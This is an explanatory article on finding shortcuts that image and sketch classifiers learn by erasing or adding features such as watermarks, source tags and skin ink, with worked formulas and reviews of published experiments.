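# Erasing and adding features in a classifier's input to find the shortcuts it has learned

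## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and sketch classifiers

A classifier is a trained model that scores each possible label for an input, such as a photograph, sentence or drawing, and outputs the label with the highest score. It can output the right label for a reason that has little to do with what the label means. For example, it may label a photograph "cow" because of the grass. People can test for this by erasing the suspected feature from an input, or adding it to an input that lacked it, then running the unchanged model again and comparing the two outputs. Hand-drawn sketches suit such tests well because a person can remove or add one stroke without touching the rest.

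Suppose a classifier tells sketches of sailboats from sketches of tents. Both contain a large triangle, which is the sail or the canvas, but a sailboat also has a hull and usually a mast. Most of the training sailboats have a line of water under the hull, and hardly any of the tents have water nearby. The hull is a core feature, which means it is part of what the label means. The line of water is an incidental feature, which often accompanies the label but isn't part of its meaning. The correct label stays the same if the sailboat is on a trailer or the tent is on a lake shore. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) makes the same distinction for photographs, and gives the example of fingers, which tend to appear in pictures of the class "band aid" but are not part of the object's definition.

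### From an input to a label

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw number per label. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the sum of the results, so that every probability is positive and together they add up to 1. The log-odds of label A against label B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and under softmax it equals the difference between the two raw numbers:

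$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = s_A - s_B$$

With two labels, log-odds of 0 means 50 percent for each, 2 means about 88 percent for A, and −2 means about 12 percent for A. With hundreds of labels, 0 means only that A and B are equally likely. Log-odds measure the effect of an edit better than percentages do. If an edit lowers the log-odds from 2 to 0, the probability of A falls from 88 to 50 percent. If it lowers them by the same amount from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8 to 98.2 percent, and someone who read only the percentages might conclude that the feature hardly mattered.

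Training changes the model's weights step by step to lower the average loss over the training set. For each example, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability shrinks. A given probability produces the same loss whether it came from the hull or from the water.

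In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put this formally. They group the training examples by pairs (*y*, *a*), where *y* is the label and *a* an incidental attribute, and point out that the optimisation does not take *a* into account. When *y* and *a* are strongly correlated and *a* is relatively easy to learn, the trained model favours *a*. Sailboats without water are rare in the invented training set, so errors on them barely change the average loss. The worst-group loss, which is the loss on whichever group does worst, would expose those errors, but only after somebody has marked which drawings have water.

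*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that cross-entropy also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. Standard optimisation methods also favour simple functions. A wavy line near the bottom of the page is a simpler predictor than a hull, which can take many shapes.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

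A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. One example is the association between water and the label "sailboat". Statisticians instead use the phrase for a correlation that is not causal because it arose by chance or because a third variable affects both of the others. Some machine learning papers call the incidental feature a "confounder", but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that this word has a different meaning in causal analysis.

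A shortcut is a decision rule, learned from a spurious correlation, that works on data like the training data and fails when the correlation breaks. Geirhos and colleagues gave the term its current meaning and illustrated it with a toy problem of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images correctly: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A three-layer fully connected network learned to go by position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched shape.

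### A shortcut planted on purpose

With ordinary data, nobody knows beforehand which rule a model will learn. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) avoided this problem by planting the shortcut themselves. They added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to the training images of four standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The patch was in a different place for each class, so a model could reach the right label by recognising what the image showed or by locating the patch.

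Suhail and Sethi trained three kinds of network on these images. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the picture, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process it as one flat list of pixels, and vision transformers (ViTs) cut it into tiles and relate every tile to every other. The researchers then measured accuracy on a test set with the same white patches and on one without them.

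Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patches and much lower without them. It fell most for the ViTs, less for the MLPs and least for the CNNs. A tester who had only the images with patches would have thought all three kinds of model excellent and had no reason to prefer one. A larger test set of such images would not have helped, because the rules "find the patch" and "read the digit" give the same label whenever patch and digit agree. Test sets are usually made by randomly splitting one collection in two, which leaves the same correlations in both the training and the test data.

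Part of the drop in accuracy on clean images may have come from their unfamiliarity, since every training image carried a patch. For further evidence, Suhail and Sethi used network inversion, which trains a generator to produce images that resemble what a classifier has learned from its training data. The images generated from the ViTs were mostly distorted remnants of the planted cue, while those from the CNNs kept coherent shapes from the original classes.

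*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), a later version of the work, added a second planted cue (a change of brightness in one region) and a variant of the ViT without positional encodings, which mark where each tile lies. The paper is inconsistent about this variant. According to its abstract, ViTs without the encodings almost entirely ignore the real image content, but according to its results section, they perform close to the CNNs, and ViTs with the encodings do worst. The results section is more plausible for a cue that consists of a position, but the variant's ranking is best left open. The two papers are consistent on the gap between CNNs and ordinary ViTs. In both, a larger learning rate, which adjusts the weights in bigger steps, also made the models depend more on the patch.

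### In the data, in the model, or in the meaning of the label

Finding that water accompanies sailboats in the training drawings establishes a correlation. Calling it a shortcut on that basis alone would conflate three questions that need different evidence.

Checking whether the correlation is in the data doesn't require a model, only counting how many of the sailboats and how many of the tents have water under them. Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of correlation a shortcut opportunity.

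The data alone cannot show whether a model uses the correlation. Suhail and Sethi trained CNNs and ViTs on the same images, with the same perfect correlation between patch and class, and the models came to depend on the patch to different degrees. Geirhos and colleagues state that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from taking the position shortcut in their stars and moons example. That looks too strong as a general rule, since the CNNs in the patch experiment lost accuracy when a position cue was missing. Suhail and Sethi also summarise a theoretical account by Hermann and colleagues, in which a model's use of a feature depends on the feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) and availability (how easily a model can extract it). On this account, an easily extracted feature can displace one that predicts the label better. A model's reliance on a feature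 is how much its output changes when that feature alone changes. Erasing and adding features are ways to measure reliance.

Editing an input cannot show whether a correlation is spurious, because that depends on the label. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find what researchers count as spurious. Only 12 used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it would not carry over to new data (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), social or ethical harm (80) and the belief that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user expects of the model. One of their examples is a photograph from ImageNet, a large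 collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that is labeled "tench", a kind of fish, and shows a person posing with the catch. The person is irrelevant to a classifier with ImageNet's labels, which include no class "angler", but central for a system that describes scenes.

People can make such judgements in bulk. For *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), paid online workers judged five features that a trained network had learned for each of ImageNet's classes. They classed 4,370 features as core and 630 as spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 of the classes, and all five were spurious in 15.

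For the sailboat classifier, it is easy to judge which features the model should use, but whether a feature correlates with the label, whether the model relies on it and whether that reliance is a problem are still separate questions. Water may appear in nearly every training image of a sailboat while the model relies on the hull. The hull also correlates with the label, but heavy reliance on it would be acceptable. If the label were "boat at sea", water would be a core feature and the developer would want the model to rely on it.

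### The Quick, Draw! drawings

Much of the research on sketch classifiers uses one collection of drawings, from Quick, Draw!, an online game Google launched in 2016. The player has 20 seconds to draw a given object while a neural network tries to identify it. The player wins the round as soon as the network succeeds, so a drawing may be left unfinished. By 2018, players had produced over 1 billion drawings in 345 categories and Google had released 50 million of them, according to its *Introducing a Web Component and Data API for Quick, Draw!* (2018).

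Each released drawing is a list of strokes, and each stroke is one continuous pen movement stored as a sequence of points. According to *Quick, Stat!* (Fernandez-Fernandez, Victores and colleagues, 2019), every point has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a time, and each drawing comes with the word the player had to draw, the player's country and a note of whether the network recognised the result. A simplified edition scales the drawings to a common canvas, drops the times and thins out the points. Fernandez-Fernandez and colleagues counted about 2 strokes in the average mountain, between 5 and 6 in the average whale and about 7 in the average book, so one line of water can be a fair share of a drawing. The files don't record what each stroke depicts, so anyone who wants to erase the water from a sailboat drawing must first decide which strokes are the water.

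A classifier can receive such a drawing as pixels or as strokes. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes the pixel version as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Where the hull meets the water, the image has dark pixels but no record of which pen movement made them or when. A model that receives strokes gets the sequence of points. Ha and Eck (2017), who introduced the collection to researchers in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, write each point as five numbers. Two give the horizontal and vertical distance from the previous point. The other three are on-off values that show whether the pen is touching the paper, about to lift, or finished with the drawing.

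Whether a model receives a sketch as pixels or as strokes affects what it can rely on. *SketchXAI* (Qu, Gryaditskaya and colleagues, 2023) compared models of both kinds on all 345 categories. ResNet-50, a standard CNN for photographs, labelled 78.8 percent of the test drawings correctly from pixels. The paper's own network, which receives the shape, location and order of the strokes through separate channels, reached 87.2 percent in its large version. The small version scored 86.1 percent with all three channels, 83.7 without order, 81.4 without location and only 31.0 without shape. Order therefore helps a little, and a finished picture does not show it. If people tend to draw the water last, only a sailboat classifier that receives strokes could pick up that habit.

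The list of strokes is useful to an experimenter whether the model receives pixels or strokes. For a model that receives pixels, the experimenter can delete the water from the list and redraw the remaining strokes, which keeps the hull's outline whole where the water crossed it. Ha and Eck's stroke format stores each point as an offset from the previous one, so for a model that uses it, the experimenter also has to add the total displacement of the deleted points to the first point after the gap. Otherwise, every later stroke shifts to a new place on the page.

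## Erasing a feature to see whether the prediction needs it

If erasing a feature lowers the score for the label, that is evidence that the model relied on the feature in that input. Many tools for explaining model outputs use the same operation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) unifies 26 existing methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, in one framework. They all simulate removing features to measure how much each one influences the output. An erase edit is a very simple case because a person picks one feature and removes it once.

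### The steps of the edit

The test starts from a hypothesis that names a feature and a label, such as "the line of water raises the score for sailboat relative to tent." The tester can then erase the line of water and compare the scores for those two labels. A hypothesis like "the classifier uses the background" is too vague because it doesn't specify what to erase.

The tester then selects the feature, which is the strokes that depict water in a sketch or the pixels that depict it in a photograph. If the selection misses part of the water, the remainder may be enough for the model to make the same prediction. If it includes the bottom of the hull, a drop in the score could come from erasing either feature.

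Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so the tester also has to choose what to put in the erased region. Blank paper is the obvious choice for a sketch. Common choices for photographs are black, grey, a blurred copy of the original region, and content from an inpainting program, which continues the surroundings into the gap.

The fill affects how much of the feature disappears. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds, erasing the area inside each bird's outline. Inception-v3, a standard photograph classifier, recognised fewer of the birds after inpainting than after greying out or blurring. This makes sense because a grey patch keeps the bird's shape, and a blurred bird keeps its colours. Every fill also adds something new to the picture, which can itself change the score.

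The last step is to run the model on both versions and subtract:

$$E_f(x) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus f})$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x* with the subscript \\*f* is the same input without feature *f*, and *s* is the score for the label in question, preferably its log-odds against a rival label. A positive result means the feature raised the score, and a negative result means the feature lowered it. A result near zero means that erasing the feature made little difference for that input and fill. Fleuret's lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input* describe the same subtraction as a simple estimate of how important a part of an image is for a given output.

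Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used a version of the formula called the weight of evidence:

$$WE_f = \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(x_{\setminus f})}{1-p(x_{\setminus f})}$$

In this formula, *p* is the probability of the label, and the odds are *p* divided by the combined probability of all other labels. The logarithm has base 2, so a result of 1 means the feature doubled the odds, and a result of 3 means it multiplied them by eight. Zintgraf and colleagues also replaced the single fill with 10 random ones that fitted the surrounding pixels, ran the model on each, and averaged the probabilities. This treats the region as unknown instead of black, but a region that is easy to predict from its surroundings will get a low value even if the model uses it.

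### Why the label alone is not enough

Suppose the log-odds of sailboat against tent fall from 3 to 1 when a tester erases the water from a drawing. The effect is 2, and the probability of sailboat falls from 95 to 73 percent, but the label is still "sailboat", so a tester who recorded only labels would see no change. In another drawing, erasing the water lowers the log-odds from 0.2 to −0.1. This changes the label to "tent", although the water mattered much less in this drawing, with an effect of only 0.3 and a fall in probability from 55 to about 48 percent.

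Checking only whether the label changes also misses features that count against the winning label. Zintgraf and colleagues tested a photograph that GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, correctly labelled "cockatoo". The bird's face was the strongest evidence for the label, but parts of its body counted against it. The researchers suspect that the network treated the white body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf". Erasing those parts would make the network more certain of "cockatoo" without changing the label.

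Softmax makes each label's probability depend on the scores of all the labels. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a label's probability can therefore drop either because there is less evidence for it or because another label has become more likely. The raw scores before softmax can distinguish these cases. In one photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring labels were all kinds of elephant. The maps of evidence for their raw scores looked much alike, but the maps for their final probabilities differed, and the ears were crucial for telling the three apart. A tester who erases the water from a photograph of a sailboat should therefore record the raw scores for both sailboat and tent.

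### From a sliding square to a brush

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, erased parts of photographs to test whether a CNN trained on ImageNet located the object or just used the surrounding context. They moved a grey square across the image and ran the network at every position. They then made two maps, showing the correct label's probability and the highest-scoring label at each position.

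One photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel affected the output most. So a feature that strongly activates part of a network may not be the one the output depends on most. Erasing a feature directly measures its effect on the output.

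A sliding square may cover half a wheel and some of the road at once. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, removed whole segments instead. Their network sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene. A program repeatedly removed whichever segment lowered the correct label's score least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. This left roughly the minimum the network needed. When the segments were object outlines from an annotated photo collection, the bed remained in 87 percent of bedrooms, a wall in 28 percent and a window in 21 percent. The bookcase remained in 96 percent of bookstores. Beds and bookcases are close to what the labels mean, so heavy reliance on them is no cause for concern.

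*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser tool that lets the user choose which region to erase. The user paints over part of a photograph, an inpainting algorithm fills the gap, and the classifier's new top five labels and scores appear almost at once. The user can erase an object such as a mast or a glove, whereas a program that places grey squares or divides the image by colour and texture may select regions that don't correspond to any object. The classifiers were SqueezeNet and MobileNet, two small networks designed to run quickly on ordinary devices. Cabrera and colleagues describe three cases.

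One photograph shows cars driving past boats moored at a dock, and the classifier's top label was "dock". The user painted out the masts of a couple of boats, and the tool replaced them with sky. The top label became "ocean liner", although the dock was still there. Masts are not part of what "dock" means, so this is a good lead for someone looking for a shortcut. The edit shows only that the masts made the difference between the two labels in this photograph, with this fill. Showing that the classifier generally needs masts to recognise a dock would take many photographs of docks, including some without sailing boats.

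For a photograph of a baseball player, the classifier's top two labels were "baseball" and "ballplayer". The user removed the ball, the glove and the base, and the tool filled the gaps with the brown dirt of the field. The classifier still recognised a baseball player, though its probabilities changed, so the three objects were not necessary for the label in this photograph. The classifier may still use them when they are present, since the rest of the player and the field may each have been enough without them. The test also doesn't show whether the classifier relied on core evidence, such as the player, or incidental evidence, such as the dirt, which the fill had increased.

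Removing a person from a photograph labelled as a water bottle changed the result to a concert. This looks like the clearest shortcut of the three, because a person is incidental to a water bottle. It is also the hardest to assess, because Cabrera and colleagues mention it in a single phrase, without a picture or scores. "Concert" may already have been a close second, or the fill may have resembled a stage. It is also odd that removing a person should make a picture look more like a concert. Without the edited image, the case shows only that removing a feature can change the label greatly.

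*Interaction as Explanation* (Yun, 2024) describes a later tool of this kind, a web page Yun built on which users mask parts of a photograph and send the result to ResNet-50. Yun tried it on five photographs, without a user study. When Yun masked everything but a coffee mug, the label remained "coffee mug" and the confidence rose to 0.74. When Yun masked the handle too, the label became "pill bottle", at 0.44 confidence. This change of label is as dramatic as the one at the dock, but it doesn't suggest a shortcut, because a handle is a core feature of a mug and a cylinder without one does look like a pill bottle.

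Yun's procedure also reverses the usual order by having users first mask what they think does not matter. With everything masked except a soccer ball, the classifier still predicted "soccer ball", with a confidence of 0.94. With everything masked except the shelves, it labeled a bakery a "tobacco shop", with a confidence of only 0.08. When Yun uncovered a person and some of the interior, the label returned to "bakery", with a confidence of 0.46. Shelves alone do not distinguish a bakery from other shops, so it is hard to argue that the classifier should have recognized the bakery from them.

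### A watermark on the cats

Google PAIR's interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (December 2022) demonstrates erasing on a model with a planted shortcut, so the answer is known in advance. It presents two models that label photographs as cats or dogs. Their results on a test set of 50 images are so similar that it is hard to say which would be better to use. On a different collection of images, one model still recognises the cats, while the other labels almost every image "dog".

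Every cat in the 50 test images has a watermark in the corner. The failing model, which the article calls the Watermark Model, learned from images in which every cat had such a watermark. The other, the Normal Model, learned from images without watermarks. The difference between the models showed up on the second collection of images, but a developer may not have such a collection. Google PAIR therefore shows how to find the problem using only the watermarked images.

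The reader can move a black box over a picture of a cat and watch the prediction. When the box covers the watermark in the bottom left corner, the Watermark Model's prediction changes from cat to dog. The cat is still fully visible, so this is strong evidence that the model relies on the corner. The Normal Model did not learn this shortcut, so the reader can compare how a model that recognises cats responds to the same black boxes.

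Moving the box by hand is slow, so the article has a program cover each cell of a grid and colour the cells by their effect on the prediction. With a coarse grid, the resulting map highlights the lower left corner for the Watermark Model. With a finer grid, it no longer does, even for the same model and photograph, because each small box covers only a piece of the watermark and the rest is enough for the prediction. A tester who saw only the finer map could conclude that the model did not use the watermark. The covered region has to include the whole feature at once, which is difficult to arrange for someone who doesn't yet know what the feature is.

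Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing even a single pixel measurably changed the classifier's output, though they had expected no difference. But it was hard to interpret which single pixels counted for a label and which against it. They found patches of 10 by 10 pixels a good compromise for ImageNet, since much larger ones gave blurry maps.

Finer grids also take more computation, because the model has to run once per cell. Halving the width of the cells quadruples the number of runs. The PAIR article therefore uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the prediction and can be computed for all pixels at once. A saliency map shows the pixels with the largest gradients. These maps are faster to make than a grid of erasures, but they don't show what the model would predict without a watermark, since a tiny change to the watermark's pixels does not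 remove it.

The article uses saliency maps to examine a model trained with watermarks on only half of the cats. It measures the share of the most salient 0.5 percent of pixels that lie inside the smallest rectangle around the watermark. For the model trained with watermarks on every cat, most of these pixels lay inside the rectangle. When the half-watermark model mistook a dog with a watermark for a cat, the map usually highlighted the watermark. This model also mistook many cats without a watermark for dogs, but very few of those maps highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been.

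Google PAIR explains this partly as a weakness of saliency maps, which are poor at highlighting something that is absent. A note adds that the half-watermarked model's mistakes on cats without a watermark may simply come from poor training, because it learned to use both the animal and the watermark, and either may be enough for a prediction. Erasing has similar problems. There is nothing to erase when a cat image has no watermark, and when it has one, the model may still predict "cat" from the face after the watermark is erased, though a tester who looks at the scores may still notice a drop.

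Another model in the article relies on the colour of the animal. Its saliency maps are misleadingly reassuring because they highlight the face and body. Covering the animal with a black box would not reveal the problem either, because the box removes both colour and shape. To separate the two, a tester would have to change only the colour.

### Leaving out one token at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, April 2026), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues automated the erase edit and applied it to tens of thousands of photographs. A vision transformer converts each tile of an image into a list of numbers called a token, and it can process any number of tokens. A program can therefore leave out a tile's token instead of painting over the tile, which avoids the distortions that a fill can cause.

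The model in the study, ViT-B/16, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 tiles of 16 by 16. The program runs it once on the complete image and then 196 more times, each time without a different token. The influence of token *k* is

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

where the first term is the probability of the correct label with all tokens and the second is its probability without token *k*. This is the erase formula with a probability as the score.

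The program also needs to know which tokens belong to the object. ImageNet's validation images come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people drew around the labelled object. Kang and colleagues use them to calculate two ratios. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) is the average influence of the tokens outside the box divided by the average influence of those inside. The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) does the same with the single most influential token on each side:

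$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

If removing the most influential token outside the box lowers the probability by 0.06, and removing the most influential one inside lowers it by 0.03, the M-TSI is 2. Kang and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign of spurious correlations. The ratio does not show how large the effects are, since drops of 0.006 and 0.003 also give 2.

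The researchers compared three versions of the same network. One learned from labelled images in the usual way. The other two began with training that needs no labels: DINO, in which a student network learns from a teacher network, and MAE, in which the network learns to reconstruct missing parts of images. From about 50,000 validation images, Kang and colleagues excluded 11,221 whose box covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. All three models labelled 26,317 of the others correctly, and at least one model got the remaining 12,458 wrong. The average scores were:

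| Model | M-TSI, all models correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all models correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The clearest result is the difference between training methods. On the images that all three models labelled correctly, DINO's M-TSI was little more than half that of the other two. The architecture and the images were the same, so the training method must account for the difference. As with the planted white patches, the models relied on the feature to different degrees even though their labels were equally correct.

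Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified images generally have lower scores, but their numbers only partly support this. The average M-TSI was lower on correctly classified images for all three models. However, the A-TSI of the supervised and MAE models was higher on these images, and so was the M-TSI of both models when the box covered more than 80 tokens.

The M-TSI also varies with the size of the object. For correctly classified images, the supervised model's M-TSI averaged 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the M-TSI is better at detecting spurious correlations around small objects. Some of the difference may simply be due to the number of tokens inside and outside the box. With a small box, the program picks the largest of more than 150 values outside and the largest of at most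 40 inside, and the largest of many values tends to be higher than the largest of a few, even if the model has no preference for the background.

A high M-TSI can reveal a shortcut, but it can also mislead. For the supervised model, the average M-TSI among correctly classified images was highest for "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35), and the same three classes led for DINO and MAE. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single token, so the models infer the label from the rest of the scene, which fits the definition of a shortcut. In sports photographs, they often rely on the people. A space bar, however, is part of a keyboard, so it would be strange to call the surrounding keys irrelevant. Some boxes are also inconsistent, covering a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and the whole field in another.

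Individual images did reveal incidental features like those Google PAIR planted. In several ImageNet photographs, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. Kang and colleagues also adapted the three models to mammograms and found examples where the influential tokens lay outside the breast, for instance on fat tissue of the chest.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the scores against known spurious correlations, for which large labelled collections rarely exist. As a partial check, they took 4,375 images from 20 classes with human-annotated core regions, added noise either to the core region or to everything else, and compared the effects. The scores and the noise test agreed on whether the model relied more on incidental features in 59.5 to 79.5 percent of the images, depending on the model and the index. The lower figure is weak support, because two unrelated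 yes-or-no tests would agree at least half the time if both usually gave the same answer.

Masking the most influential token lowered the supervised model's probability for the correct label by only 0.06 on average, while masking the 20 most influential lowered it by 0.20. A tile of 16 by 16 pixels often covers only a fragment of an object, so a model may rely on an incidental feature that spans many tiles even if no single tile has much influence. Similarly, the watermark disappeared from the map on the finer grid.

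## Adding a feature to see whether it brings about the prediction

An add edit usually starts from an input of another class and tests whether adding the suspected feature raises the score for the label that the model is thought to link with it. For the sailboat classifier, the tester takes a drawing of a tent, draws a line of water under it and runs the unchanged model again. The drawing still shows a tent, so if the output changes to "sailboat", the model has made a mistake that it did not make without the water.

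### The steps of the edit

The host is the input that receives the feature. It should clearly belong to its own class, and the added feature must not change the correct label. Adding water under a tent meets this condition, but adding a hull does not, because many people would call a triangle on a hull a sailboat, which would make "sailboat" a reasonable output.

The tester can copy the water from a real sailboat drawing, so that it resembles the water in the training data, and put it where water usually appears. The effect is the score with the feature minus the score without it:

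$$A_f(x) = s(x_{+f}) - s(x)$$

Here *x* is the host, *x* with the subscript +*f* is the host with feature *f* added, and *s* is the score for the suspected label, preferably its log-odds against the host's own label. As in the erase formula, a positive result means the feature raised the score. Suppose adding the water raises the log-odds of sailboat against tent from −3 to −1. The effect is 2, and the probability of sailboat rises from 5 to 27 percent, so the water counted towards "sailboat" even though the label is still "tent".

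The water may not account for the whole increase, since any extra line makes the drawing less like the tents in the training data. The tester should therefore also add an unrelated object of the same size to the original drawing, such as a low fence with as much ink as the water. If the fence raises the log-odds from −3 to −2.6, only 1.6 of the 2 points gained by adding water are specific to water.

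Position needs a check too. A model may respond to water at the bottom of the page and ignore the same strokes at the top, so a tester who tries only one place can miss the effect. And a single tent may happen to look a lot like a sail, in which case a small push is enough to change its label. Averaging over *n* combinations of host and position, with the control object *c* in the same place as the feature each time, gives

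$$\bar{A}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_{i,+f}) - s(x_{i,+c})\right]$$

The unedited host's score cancels out of this formula, but the tester should still record it. If the host already has a very high score for the suspected label, adding the feature is unlikely to change the label.

### A copyright tag on a sports car

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used both edits on photographs of horses. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network that had already learned from ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the local patterns in each part of a picture as a list of numbers. They did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of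 81.6 and 80.5 percent. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks the photographs with a horse above those without one.)

The researchers made heat maps of the evidence behind individual predictions. For one horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's map was strongest in the lower left corner, which contained a source tag (a line of text crediting the picture's owner). About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for years. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the tags came from the website Flickr, where a program had collected the photographs, and that the horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright watermark.

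When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They then made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it. After they added the tag, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

A car has none of a horse's own features, so this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the erase edit alone. The meadow weakens the evidence slightly, because horses often stand on grass and the classifier may already have scored this image closer to "horse" than it would a car in a car park. The researchers also didn't report a control with other lettering in the same corner, which would show whether the classifier responds to this tag or to any text. Their heat maps, averaged over all horse photographs, are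 strongest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. This supports the view that the tag matters across the class, but it doesn't measure how often adding the tag to a car photograph would change the prediction to "horse".

The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly from the padding that made the photographs square. This padding was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, and the network's output changed strongly when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

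### Ink on real skin

When someone pastes a tag into a photograph, the model may react to the pasting rather than the tag. Winkler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) by adding the feature to the skin itself. Dermatologists sometimes mark suspicious moles with violet ink, so the researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without it. They ran the photographs through a CNN trained on more than 120,000 skin images and approved as a medical device in Europe. In another set, they removed the ink by cropping each photograph to the lesion.

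The published error rates correspond to these numbers of moles:

| Photographs | Melanomas recognised (of 23) | Benign moles called melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to the mole | 23 | 3 |

Adding ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The moles were the same, so differences between patients cannot explain the change, and small differences between two photographs of one mole are unlikely to produce 41 extra errors that are all false diagnoses of melanoma. The result also shows why the hosts should come from another class. If only the melanomas had been inked, the classifier would have appeared to improve, from 22 correct answers to 23.

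The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of performance, barely reflects the problem. It is the chance that a classifier gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random benign mole, and the ink lowered it only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of many benign moles above the threshold for "melanoma", but most benign moles still scored below the actual melanomas.

The cropped photographs are harder to interpret. If cropping had removed only the ink, the classifier should have made about as many false alarms on them as on the unmarked moles, but it made 3 on the cropped photographs and 17 on the unmarked moles. Cropping must have also removed or changed something else that mattered, such as the surrounding skin or the apparent size of the mole, so comparing marked with unmarked skin measures the ink's effect better. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned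 the association because ink was common on the melanomas in its training images. That is plausible, but testing it would require counting how often ink appears in those images.

Winkler, Sies and Fink found in a follow-up that the effect of adding a scale bar, the small ruler that often appears in skin photographs, depends on the bar's exact form. Four of the bars they superimposed significantly reduced the share of benign moles that the classifier labelled correctly, to between 0 and 43.9 percent. At 0 percent, it called every benign mole a melanoma. Two of the bars also made the classifier significantly worse at ranking melanomas above benign moles. A tester who tried only a harmless bar could have concluded that the classifier ignored all scale bars.

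### An elephant in the living room

An inserted object can also change predictions about things it does not touch. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects cut from photographs into other photographs. They tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it separately. When they moved an elephant around a photograph of a living room, the detector sometimes missed it and once labelled it a chair. The detector also missed a cup and a book elsewhere in the room in some versions, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

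To measure how often this happened, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after. With a fairly loose standard for a match, the pasted object disturbed the original detections at 20.6 percent of positions. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure was 4.5 percent. So most, but not all, of the disturbance came from the pasted object covering original ones.

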